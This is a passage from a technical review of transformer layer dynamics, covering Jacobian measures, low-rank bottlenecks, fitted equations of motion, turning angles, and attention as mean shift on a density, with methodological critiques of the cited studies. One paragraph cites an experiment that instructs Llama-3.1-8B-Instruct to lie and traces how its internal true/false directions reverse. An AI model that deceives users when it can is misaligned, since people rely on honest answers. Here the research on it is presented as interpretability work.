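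The percentage is weak evidence for this. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has on average only about √(2 × 4,096/π) ≈ 51 real eigenvalues, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex. The percentage also doesn't measure how far the matrix turns vectors, since an eigenvalue counted as complex even if its imaginary part was only one millionth. The identity plus a small random matrix would have about the same percentage of complex eigenvalues while barely turning any vector.

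Their second measure, self-alignment, uses singular values. Any matrix sends a set of perpendicular input directions to a set of perpendicular output directions, multiplying each by its own gain, the singular value. Self-alignment is the overlap between the 64 input directions with the largest gains and the 64 output directions they are sent to. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 when the two sets are unrelated. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Averaged over early, middle and late layers, the values were:

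| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

Fernando and Guitchounts call Llama's early layers "near-pure rotators", but their other measurements contradict this. A pure rotation preserves all lengths, so its condition number, the largest gain divided by the smallest, is 1. In Llama's early layers it was about a million. They also report the Henrici departure, the share of a matrix's total size that its eigenvalues don't account for. It is 0 for a rotation, and in Llama it fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. The early layers are more like a matrix that multiplies the second coordinate by 5, moves the result to the first coordinate and discards everything else. Such a matrix strongly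 amplifies changes in one direction and sends them to another without being a rotation.

The near-symmetry of the late layers comes mostly from the skip connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from J, the self-alignment of the remainder, R, stayed below about 0.20 at every layer of Llama. Over the same layers, the size of R relative to J (the root of the summed squared entries of each) fell from 0.963 to 0.518. So R is far from symmetric at every depth, and late in the network it is smaller relative to the identity, which is perfectly symmetric. These results support the skip connection explanation, although Fernando and Guitchounts write that removing the skip connection rules it out. The untrained OLMo is also consistent with it, since its middle and late layers were almost perfectly symmetric before training, and training made them less so.

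The low self-alignment of R also shows that, at least for isolated blocks, the steps are not all a fixed multiple of the score, or of the gradient of any other function. If they were, R would be symmetric at every state, and so would its average. (In a fitted drift, the same asymmetry appears as circulation.) Layers may still move states toward higher density, since a step can do this without being proportional to the score.

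### The low-rank bottleneck

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives an estimate of how a small change entering one layer affects the final state. Fernando and Guitchounts summarized each product by its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the square of the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. It was 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers together. For OLMo's composed layers, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after.

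The figure of 436 is probably too low, because the calculation for Llama kept only the 512 largest singular values. The last layer of the untrained OLMo had an effective rank of about 4,006 when all singular values were kept. Training lowered the effective rank of OLMo's whole stack about eightfold, although the limit of 512 may also have reduced the untrained value. Fernando and Guitchounts report a fall of two orders of magnitude, but this holds only if one compares a single untrained layer with the whole trained stack.

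The effective rank of 6.7 shows that Llama's final state is far more sensitive to changes in a few directions than to changes in the rest, at least when each block acts without context. The paper interprets it as meaning that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive to the end, and that this limits how many independent features the model can carry from input to output. That doesn't follow, because a matrix can have a low effective rank without losing any directions. For example, a matrix that multiplies seven directions by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged has an effective rank of 7.1, yet it is invertible.

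This concentration depends on how training arranged the gains. Any square matrix can be written as its eigenvalues plus a remainder that feeds one direction into another (the Schur decomposition). When Fernando and Guitchounts deleted this remainder from each layer's mean Jacobian, the effective rank of the Llama product rose from 7.1 to 45. Doubling the remainder lowered the rank to 2.5. Replacing the remainder with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216, so the remainder's size alone does not cause the bottleneck. But 45 is still small compared with 4,096, so the eigenvalues must account for much of the narrowing too.

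### How much the Jacobians vary between states

Fernando and Guitchounts had 1,000 Jacobians for each layer, but they computed the eigenvalues, the self-alignment and the Schur decomposition from the average matrix. For individual Jacobians, they report summaries of the singular values, such as the median condition number and its interquartile range. If the singular values vary between Jacobians, the layer is not affine. If they don't vary, the layer may still not be affine, because two Jacobians can have identical singular values and apply them to entirely different directions.

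The same data could answer the question more directly. With J̄ for the mean Jacobian and ‖·‖² for the sum of squared entries, a suitable measure is

spread = average of ‖J(h) − J̄‖² ÷ average of ‖J(h) − I‖²

This ratio is 0 for an affine layer with a nonzero linear part, and 1 for the layer with the step |x|, whose slopes average to zero. Subtracting the identity in the denominator keeps the skip connection from making every layer look uniform.

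Without such a measure, the average matrix is little evidence about nonlinearity. If hidden states were Gaussian, the mean Jacobian would equal the matrix of the best affine fit, by Stein's lemma. Real hidden states are not Gaussian, but the mean Jacobian, like an affine fit, still discards whatever differs from state to state. Averaging may also make late layers look closer to the identity than they are, because large R matrices that vary between states can have a small average.

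Aubry and colleagues come closer to comparing individual Jacobians. They computed R in more than 30 language models with the surrounding prompt in place, including the effect of a change at one position on the step at a later one. They then took the input and output directions with the largest gains in one Jacobian and tested whether another Jacobian connects the same pairs of directions. In trained models, the Jacobians for a token's effect on its own step agreed strongly across tokens. For effects between positions, the agreement varied from pair to pair. Jacobians at different depths also agreed. Untrained models showed no such agreement across tokens or depths.

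Agreement between tokens suggests that the most amplified directions change less from state to state than they could. The comparison covers only these leading directions, so it doesn't measure how much of the Jacobian stays fixed. The agreement score can also be high without any agreement. It is calculated by dividing the square root of the summed squared mismatches by the sum of the gains, then subtracting the result from 1. With ten equal gains and no agreement, the score would still be 1 − √10/10, or about 0.68. The contrast with untrained models is therefore more informative than a high score alone. Aubry and colleagues also found that models with more agreement across layers did better on benchmarks (R² = 0.80), but this correlation doesn't show how nonlinear the layers are.

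Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the leading output directions of one Llama layer overlap with the leading input directions of the next no more than chance would predict. This is compatible with agreement across layers. For example, every layer could be most sensitive to changes in one set of directions and add its response in another. Different layers would then share one set of input directions and one set of output directions, but each layer's output would fall outside the directions to which the next is most sensitive.

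But this arrangement would undermine Aubry and colleagues' explanation of why hidden states grow with depth. They assume that the leading input and output directions coincide, which fits poorly with a self-alignment below 0.20 for R. They also treat the step as R·h, the derivative multiplied by the state. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward network both normalize h first, so rescaling h leaves the step unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalization). The derivative along h is therefore zero, so R·h is zero even though the step is not.

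### Exact linear equivalents for a single input

Multiplying a model's ordinary Jacobian by its input therefore does not, in general, give its output. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version of his paper, shows this failure for whole models, whereas his frozen matrices reproduce the output. Freezing works because each operation in these models can be written as A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. With x* for the input vectors of one text, holding every such factor at its value for that text gives one matrix Aᵢ(x*) for each token and

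output = Σ Aᵢ(x*)·xᵢ*

In double-precision arithmetic, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³ for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

This accuracy follows from algebra and would be just as high for an untrained model. For any function and any single nonzero input x with output y, the matrix y·xᵀ/|x|² maps x exactly to y. For the step |x|, the frozen factor is 1 at x = 3 and −1 at x = −3, and both are exact. A model can therefore have an exact matrix for each text even when no single matrix works for many texts, which is why Golden calls his maps "pointwise" linear. He expects the matrix to change greatly over a short distance but does not measure by how much.

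The structure of the frozen matrices may be more informative than their accuracy. Golden measured their stable rank, the sum of the squared gains divided by the largest squared gain. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so a single direction dominates. Fernando and Guitchounts cite his results as support for their bottleneck, but acknowledge that a frozen matrix does not measure the response to a small change.

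For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". This is partly automatic, because the matrices have to add up to the model's actual output, and a matrix with one dominant direction maps almost every input to that direction. The words that appear at intermediate layers, such as "bridge" and "highway", need more explanation because they are not simply the model's final choice.

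Golden also computed the frozen matrices of an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied them by the input vectors of a new phrase, and mixed the result into that layer's states. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning, but he gives only three examples. If the matrix has one dominant output direction, as the matrices for the final output do, its product with almost any phrase points along the same line. Mixing it in is then close to adding a fixed vector, which would work even if the rest of the matrix were useless for the new phrase.

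## Equations of motion fitted to paths through the layers

Physicists describe a particle drifting through a fluid with an equation that has two parts, a push that depends on where the particle is and random jolts from the surrounding molecules. An equation of this kind, called a Langevin equation, can also describe a hidden state if depth takes the place of time:

h_next = h + drift(h) + noise

The drift is the predicted step for a state at h, and each layer needs its own drift because it has its own weights. The noise is the scatter around that prediction. The text fully determines every step in a trained transformer's layers, so the scatter comes from influences outside the current state, mainly the vectors at earlier positions, and from any dependence on h that the chosen form of drift cannot express. A linear drift with the right amount of noise can therefore reproduce the spread of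 the states even if the layers are strongly nonlinear. Testing for nonlinearity requires fitting several kinds of drift to the same states and comparing their predictions.

Such equations can also describe how states change along the text instead of through the layers. *Chaos in reason* distinguishes a horizontal trajectory, which follows the newest token's state at one layer as the model generates text, from a vertical trajectory, which follows one token through the layers. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) fitted drift and noise to horizontal trajectories, using the final-layer state at the end of each generated sentence. A single linear map explained about 51% of the variance of the next sentence's state, and a model that switches between four linear maps explained about 68%. Neither figure describes a single layer, because the language model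 runs all its layers many times and takes in many new tokens between the end of one sentence and the end of the next.

### One path per prompt, with a linear drift

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation of motion to the paths of hidden states through GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and states of 1,024 numbers. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into several thousand chunks of 50 tokens and followed the hidden state of each chunk's last token through the layers. The paths clustered tightly around a common route.

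They derived the drift from the shape of the cloud of states at each layer, without regressing later states on earlier ones. For each layer t, a singular value decomposition gives perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in order of how far the states extend along them, with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Their prediction for a layer τ steps later is

x(t + τ) ≈ U(t + τ) · S · U(t)ᵀ · x(t)

The columns of U are the directions, and S is a diagonal matrix with entries σᵢ(t + τ)/σᵢ(t). The formula expresses a state in the directions of layer t, scales each coordinate by the factor by which the cloud has grown along that direction, and rotates the result into the directions of the later layer.

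The predicted clouds looked very similar to the real ones. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell predicted states from true ones, and its accuracy was between 46% and 61%, where 50% is chance. But most of this agreement follows from how they constructed the map. It turns a cloud with the spread of layer t into a cloud with exactly the spread of the later layer, regardless of where each state ends up. If the later states were shuffled among the chunks so that every path led to the wrong destination, the directions and sizes would stay the same, and so would the predicted cloud.

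Matching directions by rank can fail even for an exactly linear layer, which a least-squares map would fit without error. Suppose the states have standard deviations of 2 and 1 along two axes, and a layer divides the first coordinate by 10. The second axis now has the larger spread, so matching by rank sends the old first coordinate to the second axis. Almost every individual prediction is wrong, although the predicted cloud has the right shape.

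The map also keeps the full spread of the cloud, while regression shrinks uncertain predictions toward the mean. If the true and predicted values of a coordinate have equal means and variances and a correlation of ρ, the map explains a share 2ρ − 1 of the variance, while least squares explains ρ². At ρ = 0.5 the map does no better than predicting the mean. The map therefore describes the cloud's movement well but is a poor test of whether individual states move linearly. Sarfati and colleagues call it improbable that a linear transformation could replace a transformer layer, and they attribute the noise to predicting from one position's state without the rest of the prompt.

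#### What the noise looks like

The prediction errors were approximately Gaussian with a mean of zero, and their variance grew by about 20% per layer. The variance depended only on the destination layer, so predicting a given layer from the one before it produced errors as large as predicting it from a dozen layers earlier.

Independent jolts would accumulate across layers, which does not match the measured errors. Sarfati and colleagues turned their formula into a continuous equation with fresh noise at every moment. Under that equation, the error variance after twelve layers should be at least five times the variance after one. The measured errors must therefore include a component that is present even in the shortest predictions. Mismatched directions could produce this component, especially among the many directions with similar spreads, because their order can easily change between layers.

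They also concluded that the noise is equally strong in all directions, because the errors had similar distributions in nearly all coordinates and showed no correlations between them. But correlations too weak to see in a plot can still matter in a space this large. If every pair of the 1,024 coordinates had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance along the direction that weights all coordinates equally would be 11 times that of a single coordinate. Quemy later found that the noise in other models is correlated and changes with the state.

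#### Simulations and other models

To test the continuous equation, Sarfati and colleagues started ten simulated paths from each real state at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and ran them to layer 16. In the four directions of largest spread, the clouds of simulated states closely resembled the real ones. The simulation covered only four layers, and the comparison was between whole clouds, so it didn't test whether each path ended in the right place.

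They also tested how many directions the model's predictions depend on. Keeping only the 256 leading directions of 1,024 after each layer changed the predicted next-token distribution by only about 10% as much as switching to an unrelated text would, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare distributions. They therefore describe the paths as roughly 256-dimensional. The loss may not be negligible, though, since a similar cut tripled perplexity in experiments by Salfati, a different author with a similar name.

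Training produces the pattern. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the rule for the noise did not hold. When Sarfati and colleagues randomized only layers 13 to 24, the states stopped travelling at layer 12 and scattered around the positions they had reached. Random token sequences passed through the trained model followed paths close to those of real text, but a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer.

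Llama 2 7B followed the same rules as GPT-2 with different constants. So did Mistral 7B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, except at the last layer, where the errors were much larger than expected. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have altered the last layer. Another possibility is that last layers generally make larger changes. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in every architecture compared, the final layer tended to change a state's direction more than the middle layers did.

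In Salfati's rough estimates for Mistral 7B, an ordinary linear map fitted the last block better than the early and middle ones, so the last-layer errors don't show that this layer is especially nonlinear. The rotation and stretch may fail there because the layer reorders the directions of the cloud, which a linear map can also do.

### Mean trajectories and three kinds of drift

Quemy also used a drift with noise, but he fitted several drifts and scored each on tokens left out of the fit. He ran 25,000 Wikipedia articles, cut to 128 tokens each, through Pythia-160M and averaged the hidden states that came just before each token. Dropping tokens that occurred fewer than five times left 25,268 mean trajectories. Each has 13 points, one for the input to the first layer and one for the output of each of the twelve layers. He repeated the main fits on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers.

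The averages for rare tokens are noisy. Quemy split each token's occurrences into two random halves and compared their averages at the final layer. For tokens seen five times, the resulting error was 40% of the typical distance between different tokens, compared with 2% for tokens seen more than a thousand times.

Since nearest-neighbour methods need few dimensions, he projected the states onto 16 directions shared by all layers. He rescaled the clouds to equal size before choosing the directions, because otherwise the late layers, with their longer vectors, would have dominated the choice. He then estimated the drift in three ways:

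- The nearest-neighbour estimate finds the 64 training states closest to a given state and averages their steps. The scatter of those 64 steps gives the noise. It assumes no formula for the drift, but it needs the neighbours to be truly close.
- The affine estimate fits one matrix and one offset per layer by least squares.
- The quadratic estimate adds the products of all pairs of coordinates, including squares. With 16 coordinates, this gives 153 coefficients for each coordinate of the step, against 17 for the affine map.

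The quadratic drift predicted held-out steps better at every layer of both models when there was enough data to fit it. The R² values below are medians over layers.

| Model | Directions kept | Affine R² | Quadratic R² | Layers where quadratic is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 12 of 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 12 of 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 12 of 12 |
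| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 12 of 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 8 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 24 of 24 |
| Pythia-410M | 16 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 24 of 24 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 24 of 24 |
| Pythia-410M | 64 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 9 of 24 |

The drop in the last row comes from a shortage of data. With 64 directions, the quadratic map has 2,145 coefficients per coordinate, and Quemy had only 9,549 training trajectories for Pythia-410M. When he cut the Pythia-160M data to the same number of trajectories, the quadratic map did better at only 4 of 12 layers.

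The nearest-neighbour estimate beat the affine map at 11 of 12 layers with 16 directions, but at only one layer with 64. The paper attributes this decline to the estimator, because the neighbours lie farther away as the number of directions grows. The estimate's poor result with 64 directions is therefore not evidence that the layers are affine.

A curved drift had its largest advantage at the final layer, where the nearest-neighbour estimate explained 96% of the variance and the affine map explained 66%. In Quemy's data, this last step includes the normalization before the model's output, and that normalization is nonlinear by design. With the last step excluded, the quadratic drift still fit better than the affine map at all 11 remaining layers of Pythia-160M and all 23 of Pythia-410M.

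He also compared the models by log-likelihood, which depends on how accurately a model describes the noise as well as the drift. When both models used the same type of noise, the nearest-neighbour estimate beat the affine map at all 12 layers. When only the affine model could represent correlations between the noise in different coordinates, it did better at 8 of the 12. Comparing linear and nonlinear models that use different kinds of noise may therefore lead to the wrong choice of drift.

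### An affine flow that looks curved

Projection can produce a gap like the one between 0.69 and 0.83 even when the layers are linear, so the gap does not establish that the layers are nonlinear. Suppose every state has two coordinates, x and y, and the states lie on the parabola y = x². A layer adds y to x and leaves y unchanged, which is a linear operation. A researcher who keeps only x observes a step of y = x², so a quadratic drift fits perfectly and an affine one fits badly. The quadratic term comes from the arrangement of the states on a parabola.

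Quemy tested for this by building an artificial flow that is affine in all 768 dimensions. At each layer he fitted an affine map at full width, applied it to the real states, and added noise in the form of the map's error on another token chosen at random. He then projected the result onto the same directions and compared the quadratic and affine drifts again.

With 16 directions, the quadratic drift also did better at all 12 layers of this affine flow, and its median advantage was 88% of its median advantage on the real flow. The median of the per-layer advantages on the real flow is 0.083, which is less than the difference between the two medians in the table. On a Gaussian cloud with the real mean and covariance, the same construction gave the quadratic drift no advantage at any layer. In a Gaussian cloud, the best guess of the dropped coordinates is an affine function of the kept ones,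 so dropping them cannot make an affine flow look curved. Most of the apparent curvature therefore comes from the bent shape of the real cloud.

The artificial flow matters less as the projection keeps more directions. With 64 directions, it reproduced 0.018 of the real advantage of 0.042, a little under half. Real nonlinearity may account for the rest, but both numbers depend so much on the projection's dimension that the full-width comparison is more informative.

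Projection could distort other studies in the same way. A researcher who plots hidden states in a few leading directions and sees curved motion may be seeing a linear layer act on a curved cloud. The researcher could also mistake a nonlinear layer for a linear one, because the plot would not show a nonlinear effect in the dropped directions.

### The nonlinear share at full width

A quadratic map in 768 dimensions would need almost 300,000 coefficients per output, far more than the number of trajectories. Quemy instead fitted an affine map and trained a neural network to see how much more variance it could explain. For mean trajectories, the affine map explained 58% to 91% of the variance of the step, depending on the layer, and the network added only 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points.

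To estimate how much nonlinearity the network misses, Quemy planted a known nonlinear term that made up 10% of the step and measured how much of it the network recovered. He also trained the network on data with no nonlinear term, to see how much it gains when there is nothing to find. The corrected share is

non-affine share = (gain on real data − gain on affine data) ÷ fraction of the planted term recovered

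For mean trajectories, the median difference in the numerator is 0.019 and the network recovered 55% of the planted term. Dividing the first by the second gives a share of about 3%. For individual states, the difference is 0.085 and the recovery is 62%, which gives 14%. Quemy's published median is higher, at 17%, presumably because he corrects each layer separately before taking the median. Across layers, the share ranges from 2% to 25%.

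Projection changes the raw gains greatly, but the corrected estimates stay similar. With 16 directions, the network gained up to 0.34 on individual states even when the underlying flow was affine, because the cloud of states is bent, and up to 0.59 on the real flow. After subtraction and correction, the median share was 20% with both 16 and 64 directions, close to the full-width estimate. For mean trajectories, the estimates stayed between 2% and 5% at every width.

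The method relies on the network learning the model's own nonlinearity about as easily as the planted term. Experiments by Balogh and by Razzhigaev and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because linear approximations failed badly at a small number of positions. A training set of 64,000 states may contain too few of these positions for the network to learn them, in which case the true share would be higher than 17%. The true share would be lower if the planted term was harder to learn than the model's own nonlinearity.

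#### What no function of one state explains

At the layer where the affine fit to individual states was worst, it left 55% of the step unexplained. The largest non-affine share at any layer was 25%, so even if it occurred at this layer, about 30% of the step must come from the states at other positions or from nonlinearity that the correction missed. At the layer with the best fit, nonlinearity and the states at other positions together account for at most 8%.

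Context can thus matter more than nonlinearity at some layers of Pythia-160M. Whipp's results for the same model suggest that the feed-forward networks contribute much of the nonlinear portion of a block. Quemy's fits don't separate their contribution from that of attention.

#### Why averages look affine

A mean trajectory can look almost affine even if every individual step is strongly nonlinear. Suppose a layer's step is given by ReLU, a common activation function that is 0 for negative x and x for positive x. Suppose also that the states before a given token vary with context around their mean m with a standard deviation of 10, while the means of different tokens range only from −1 to 1. Each token's average step then combines contexts from both sides of the bend at 0, so over this range of means it stays within about 0.02 of the straight line 3.99 + m/2.

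Averaging also makes the step less predictable from the state, because two tokens can have the same mean state but different spreads around it. For example, if the step is x², a token whose states are all 0 and a token whose states are −3 and 3 both have a mean state of 0, but their mean steps are 0 and 9. This may explain part of the variance that neither map could predict for mean trajectories.

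Quemy defines the "depth flow" in his title as the set of mean trajectories. His full-width results show that the steps of these trajectories are nearly affine in Pythia-160M, so his evidence supports the title's claim of nonlinearity better for individual states than for the averages it describes. He also fitted the curved drifts to individual states on a larger scale, using about three million positions from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. The quadratic drift fit best at all 12 layers, but this comparison used projected states, so the shape of the cloud may again account for much of the advantage.

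All of this evidence comes from one family of small models, and Whipp's comparison with GPT-2 shows how much models of the same size can differ. The 17% figure is therefore weak evidence about any large current model that hasn't been measured.

### Simulating whole paths

An equation of motion should generate whole paths in addition to predicting single steps. Quemy started each held-out token at its real initial state and applied the fitted drift and noise twelve times, without using the real states in between. The simulated tokens were too close together. Their spread was 0.53 times the real spread in the middle of the network, 0.87 times just before the final step, and about a quarter of the real spread after that step.

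He ruled out repeated averaging over neighbours as the cause of the shrinkage, because the same procedure doubled the spread of an artificial cloud that should have kept its size. He also ruled out accumulated errors in the affine maps, because chaining those maps expanded the cloud to 1.7 times the real spread.

This is probably because the simulation redraws the noise at every layer. If the equation underestimates a token's step by 1 in the same direction at each of twelve layers, the errors add up to 12. Twelve independent errors of size 1 partly cancel and typically add up to √12, or about 3.5. Real tokens seem closer to the first case. The word "dog" may keep moving differently from the average token at its location because its contexts have something in common at every layer, while a simulated token loses any such difference after one step.

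Quemy checked this by giving each simulated token the whole sequence of errors that the equation made on one real token. The drift and the overall size of the noise stayed the same. Before the final step, the simulated spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real spread, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 times for independent draws. The final step still halved the simulated spread.

The result shows that the errors at successive layers are related. Token identity is one possible explanation, and the projection may be another. The projection keeps 16 directions and leaves out 752, whose values mostly carry over from one layer to the next, so a missing coordinate can repeatedly push the same token in a similar direction. The repaired simulation also takes its errors from real paths, so it isn't yet a rule that could generate new paths, as Quemy acknowledges. A better equation would need a memory for each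 token or a fuller description of the token's state.

### Turning angles

Some researchers describe the shape of a path without fitting an equation to it, for example by measuring the turning angle between successive steps. This angle is 0 degrees if the state continues in a straight line and 180 degrees if it reverses.

Pandey and colleagues computed the average turning angle for 150 short prompts in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 30 prompts of each type. Converted to degrees, the averages were:

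| Type of prompt | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variations in wording ("a cat", "the cat") | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Single words ("eagle", "ferry") | 29 | 31 | 28 |
| Ambiguous words in a sentence | 33 | 35 | 32 |
| Analogies | 35 | 37 | 33 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 45 | 48 | 41 |

The turns were sharpest between about 20% and 45% of the way through each network. Pandey and colleagues propose that the average angle measures how much computation a prompt requires, and that it might flag difficult inputs without labelled data.

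The prompts also differ in length, and the method is sensitive to length. Pandey and colleagues average the states over all tokens of a prompt at each layer, so a path follows this average rather than any single state in the model. The average for a reasoning prompt of several sentences covers many more tokens than the average for "a cat". In untrained models the differences between prompt types fell below 3 degrees, but this doesn't exclude an effect of length, because a trained model may process long prompts differently whether or not they require reasoning.

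Length can't explain everything in the table. Single words turned almost twice as much as variations in wording, which are as long or longer. The paper's own explanation doesn't easily account for this difference either, because "eagle" doesn't obviously need more computation than "a cat". A caption in the section on ambiguous words also attributes one of its ratios to "mock data". The angles need an independent replication, preferably with prompts of equal length and one path per token.

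*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* follows individual tokens through a 12-layer BERT. In a 69-word paragraph about a library, the path of "to" turned most sharply, while the paths of "the", "is" and "of" were fairly straight. One paragraph can't show which words turn most in general, but this example is evidence against treating the turning angle simply as a measure of how much meaning a word carries.

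Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so di Sipio and his co-authors count angles below 80 degrees as flat and those above 100 as sharp. By this standard, even the reasoning prompts of Pandey and colleagues have flat paths on average. Averaging over tokens probably contributes to this flatness, because it cancels some of the movement that differs between tokens in a prompt.

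The average turning angle is also a poor measure of how direct a path is overall. Thirty-six equal steps that each turn 10 degrees the same way form a closed loop, but a zigzag that turns 60 degrees left and right in alternation is only 15% longer than a straight line between its ends. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) therefore combines the turning angle with the ratio of path length to end-to-end distance when comparing the words of a text.

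#### Comparing paths instead of measuring bends

Differences between paths can sometimes show whether the layers are nonlinear, though the bends in a single path cannot. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the direction at each layer from the average state for false statements to the average state for true ones. Once the model had separated true from false, the two directions were roughly parallel. They began to rotate apart in the middle layers and were almost opposite by the later layers.

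A fully affine model could not produce this reversal. If every layer were affine in the vectors at all positions taken together, changing the instruction would add the same vector to the state for every statement. Subtracting the false average from the true one would cancel that vector, so the two directions would be identical at every layer. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed the instruction, so the two sets of statements may differ slightly, but hardly by enough to reverse a direction.

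The nonlinearity could be in the attention weights, the feed-forward networks or the normalization, and the rotation does not show which. Attention is clearly involved. When Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) from the lying runs into the honest ones, both the rotation and the model's answers changed. Copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. If the drift depended only on the state at one position, the effect of the information these heads bring in from other positions would be treated as noise.

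## When theory says a layer moves tokens toward dense regions

The equations of motion in the previous section treat the influence of other positions as noise. Several groups of mathematicians instead model attention as an interaction among all the tokens of one text. They mostly leave out the feed-forward networks, and they prove that the tokens gather into clusters. For an idealized form of attention, each token moves in the direction in which the density of the surrounding tokens increases.

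### Attention as a step up a density

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the hidden states of one text's tokens at some layer. A kernel density estimate with a Gaussian bump of width h on each token has this score at a point y:

score(y) = (m(y) − y)/h², with m(y) = Σ wⱼxⱼ

wⱼ = exp(−|y − xⱼ|²/2h²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−|y − xₖ|²/2h²)

Here m(y) is a weighted average of the tokens, with the most weight on those nearest y. The weights are a softmax of the negative squared distances, so m(y) has the form of an attention output, with y as the query and each xⱼ as both key and value. Moving y to m(y) is one step of mean shift, an algorithm that finds clusters by moving points uphill on a density estimate.

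Suppose three tokens sit at 0, 1 and 4 on a line, with h = 1. For the token at 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.607, 1 and 0.011, so the weighted mean is 1.044/1.618, or about 0.65. The token moves toward its nearer neighbour at 0, and the estimated density at its location rises by about 8% if the three kernels stay centred at 0, 1 and 4.

In a transformer, all the tokens move at once. After one such step, they are at 0.38, 0.65 and 3.97. After the second step, the first two tokens are 0.01 apart, but the third has moved only 0.05. It takes about twenty more steps to join them.

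Standard attention scores a pair of tokens by a dot product instead of a distance, which can change the result completely. Ilin, Sushko and Krishna (2026), in *DiScoFormer*, give the exact relation:

exp(y·x) = exp(½|y|²) · exp(½|x|²) · exp(−½|y − x|²)

The factor with |y|² is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax. The factor with |x|² does not cancel, so dot-product attention gives extra weight to long vectors. In the example, the attention weights for the token at 1 would be proportional to 1, 2.7 and 54.6. The token would move to 3.79, next to the isolated token, where the original density is 38% lower.

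The extra factor disappears if all keys have the same length. *FLSL* (2023), a paper on training image models, shows that the mean-shift update therefore matches attention for normalized vectors. Computing attention scores directly from distance also removes the factor. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) describes a variant that does this, and it resembles a mean-shift step when the query, key and value matrices are all the identity.

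The skip connection causes a further mismatch. *Deja Vu* (2023) points out that mean shift replaces y with m(y), whereas a transformer adds the attention output to y. Adding 0.65 to the token at 1 would move it to 1.65, away from its neighbour. Normalization removes this mismatch too. If every state has length 1, only movement along the surface of the sphere matters, and y is perpendicular to that surface. The vectors m(y) and m(y) − y therefore have the same component along the surface, so adding m(y) to y and rescaling to length 1 turns y toward m(y).

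A transformer can also learn density estimation when trained to do so. Ilin and colleagues trained a four-layer model with about 800,000 parameters to output the density and score of a set of sample points. Its average first-layer attention closely matched Gaussian kernel weights, though individual heads specialized in distant points or particular directions. This shows that the architecture can compute a score, but a language model is trained to predict tokens instead.

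### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, study the idealized case in detail. They treat tokens as particles on a sphere and depth as continuous time t, and set the query, key and value matrices to the identity:

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

Pᵢ removes the part of the vector perpendicular to the sphere at xᵢ. β sets how sharply attention concentrates on similar tokens and corresponds to 1/h². The right-hand side is 1/β times the gradient, along the sphere, of log Σⱼ exp(β y·xⱼ) at y = xᵢ. Each token therefore moves up the gradient of the smoothed log-density of the tokens in its own text.

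A single number, the interaction energy, keeps track of the whole text:

E = (1/2β) · average over all pairs of exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

Apart from a constant, E is the smoothed density at the tokens' own locations, averaged over the tokens. For two tokens at right angles and β = 1, the average is (2e + 2)/4, or 1.86, counting each token's pairing with itself. If the tokens merge, the average rises to e, or 2.72. Attention does not follow the gradient of E exactly, because the softmax divides the pull on each token by a different total. This changes how fast each token moves but not its direction, so E still rises. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument rigorous and extends it to any symmetric query-key matrix D. The energy, now with xᵢ·Dxⱼ in the exponent, rises if the value matrix equals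 D and falls if it equals −D.

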